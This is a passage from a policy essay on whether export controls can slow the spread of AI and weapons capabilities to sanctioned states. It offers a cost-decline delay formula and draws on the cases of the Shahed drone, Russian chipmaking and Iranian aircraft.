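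In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. She distinguishes controls on the most advanced systems from controls on a fixed level of ability. The most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to train, so the number of developers to watch stays small, but a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares containing it to policing uranium in a world where a bomb needs less and less of it, until officials would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

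Toner calls the interval before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and would use it to improve defences such as power grid security. The argument is mainly about terrorists, and Toner accepts that chip controls are more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters. The same distinction applies to sanctioned states. Keeping Russia from training one of the world's best models is a plausible aim, but image recognition for drones requires a fixed level of ability that Russia has probably already reached.

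### How much time a higher price buys

A short calculation shows why the rate at which costs fall matters so much. It is an illustration and not part of RAND's model. Suppose a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, so that after t years it is C/k^t. A control multiplies the cost by m. The buyer then has to wait until the falling cost has cancelled the increase, which happens when k^t = m. Solving for t gives

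delay = ln m / ln k years.

If the capability costs $100 million at first and its cost falls tenfold a year, the buyer who values it at $20 million waits about eight and a half months to buy it. If a control doubles the starting cost to $200 million, the wait is a year. The control adds a little under four months, and it would add the same delay for a buyer with any other budget who had to wait for the price to fall.

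| Increase in cost from the control | Cost falls by 1.4 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 years | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 times | 6.8 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |

The rate of 1.4 is loosely based on the drone's reported price, which fell from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025, a factor of 1.42 a year. But the first figure is a contract price that included Iran's profit, and the second is an estimate of Russia's production cost. Iran said that it could build the drone for $30,000 to $50,000 from the start. The cost of manufacture may therefore have fallen much more slowly, or not at all.

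For AI, the rate depends on whether the buyer wants to train a model or run one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months, which makes k nearly 3 before counting cheaper hardware. In 2025 it found that the price of running a model of a given ability had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. A k of 10 is therefore well above the estimate for training and well below the median for running. Both estimates use data from before 2026, so the current rates may differ.

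A control would have to make the capability 100 times as expensive to gain two years at a k of 10. No drone control raised costs by nearly that much. If electronics account for $10,000 of a $70,000 drone, to use the invented parts bill, a 50 per cent premium on them raises the drone's total cost by less than 8 per cent, which gains less than three months at a k of 1.4.

The formula assumes that the cost falls smoothly and that the buyer can get the capability at some price, but neither always holds. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a suitable model, the cost of obtaining the weights drops to almost nothing in a day, and a control that had doubled the cost of training no longer matters to anyone willing to download the model. An outright shortage, however, can last much longer than the formula suggests, because a buyer who cannot get an ASML machine at any price has to wait for someone to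 build an alternative.

### Where sanctioned states stayed behind

The Shahed is famous because it spread. A study of sanctions would look very different if it began with weapons that Russia and Iran failed to build, so the comparison also needs cases in which the buyer remained technologically behind.

Russia went from a licence to thousands of drones in two years but could not do anything similar with advanced processors, and its chipmaking is the more relevant comparison for AI. Before 2022, Russian companies designed processors and paid TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC stopped after the invasion of Ukraine, and no Russian factory could replace it. Mikron, the country's largest chipmaker, worked mostly with processes of 90 nanometres and above, which leading manufacturers had introduced about two decades earlier. In 2024 Russian officials announced a domestic lithography machine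 for 350-nanometre chips, a standard from the 1990s.

As with the few dozen Limbach engines, smuggling was enough to maintain a small fleet of Iranian combat aircraft but not to create a large modern one. Four decades after the 1979 revolution, Iran's air force still relied heavily on American F-4s, F-5s and F-14s that the previous government had bought. Smuggled and home-made spare parts kept some of them flying. The Kowsar, which Iran presented as a domestic fighter in 2018, closely resembles the F-5, whose first prototype flew in 1959.

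The controls do not fully explain either failure, because modern fighters and advanced chips are extremely hard to make. Most countries that face no sanctions cannot build them. Soviet and Russian chipmakers were behind for decades before 2022, partly because of Cold War export controls and partly because of weaknesses in their own industry. The controls most clearly affected purchases. Russia could no longer have its processors made in Taiwan, and a UN embargo kept Iran from buying combat aircraft between 2010 and 2020. Iran did not quickly acquire a modern fleet after the embargo lapsed, so a lack of money and the caution of possible sellers must have mattered too.

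Controls therefore seem to hold best when a product is hard to make and only a few suppliers could sell it. China's difficulty with advanced lithography fits this pattern, and so do the newest data-centre chips. The Shahed meets neither condition. The Jetson doesn't either when used as a drone part, because Russia could probably replace it with a Chinese board after some software work. The weights of a leading model are hard to make, but once they are public, anyone can supply them.

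Iran's difficulty in buying aircraft also suggests that successful controls on one weapon can push a country toward another. Iran could not buy modern fighters, so it had good reason to look for another way to strike distant targets, and missiles and cheap drones provided one. Nobody can show how much the shortage of aircraft contributed to the Shahed, and Iran might have built it anyway. Similarly, a state that cannot get enough chips to train large AI models may put its effort into small ones that run on hardware nobody restricts.
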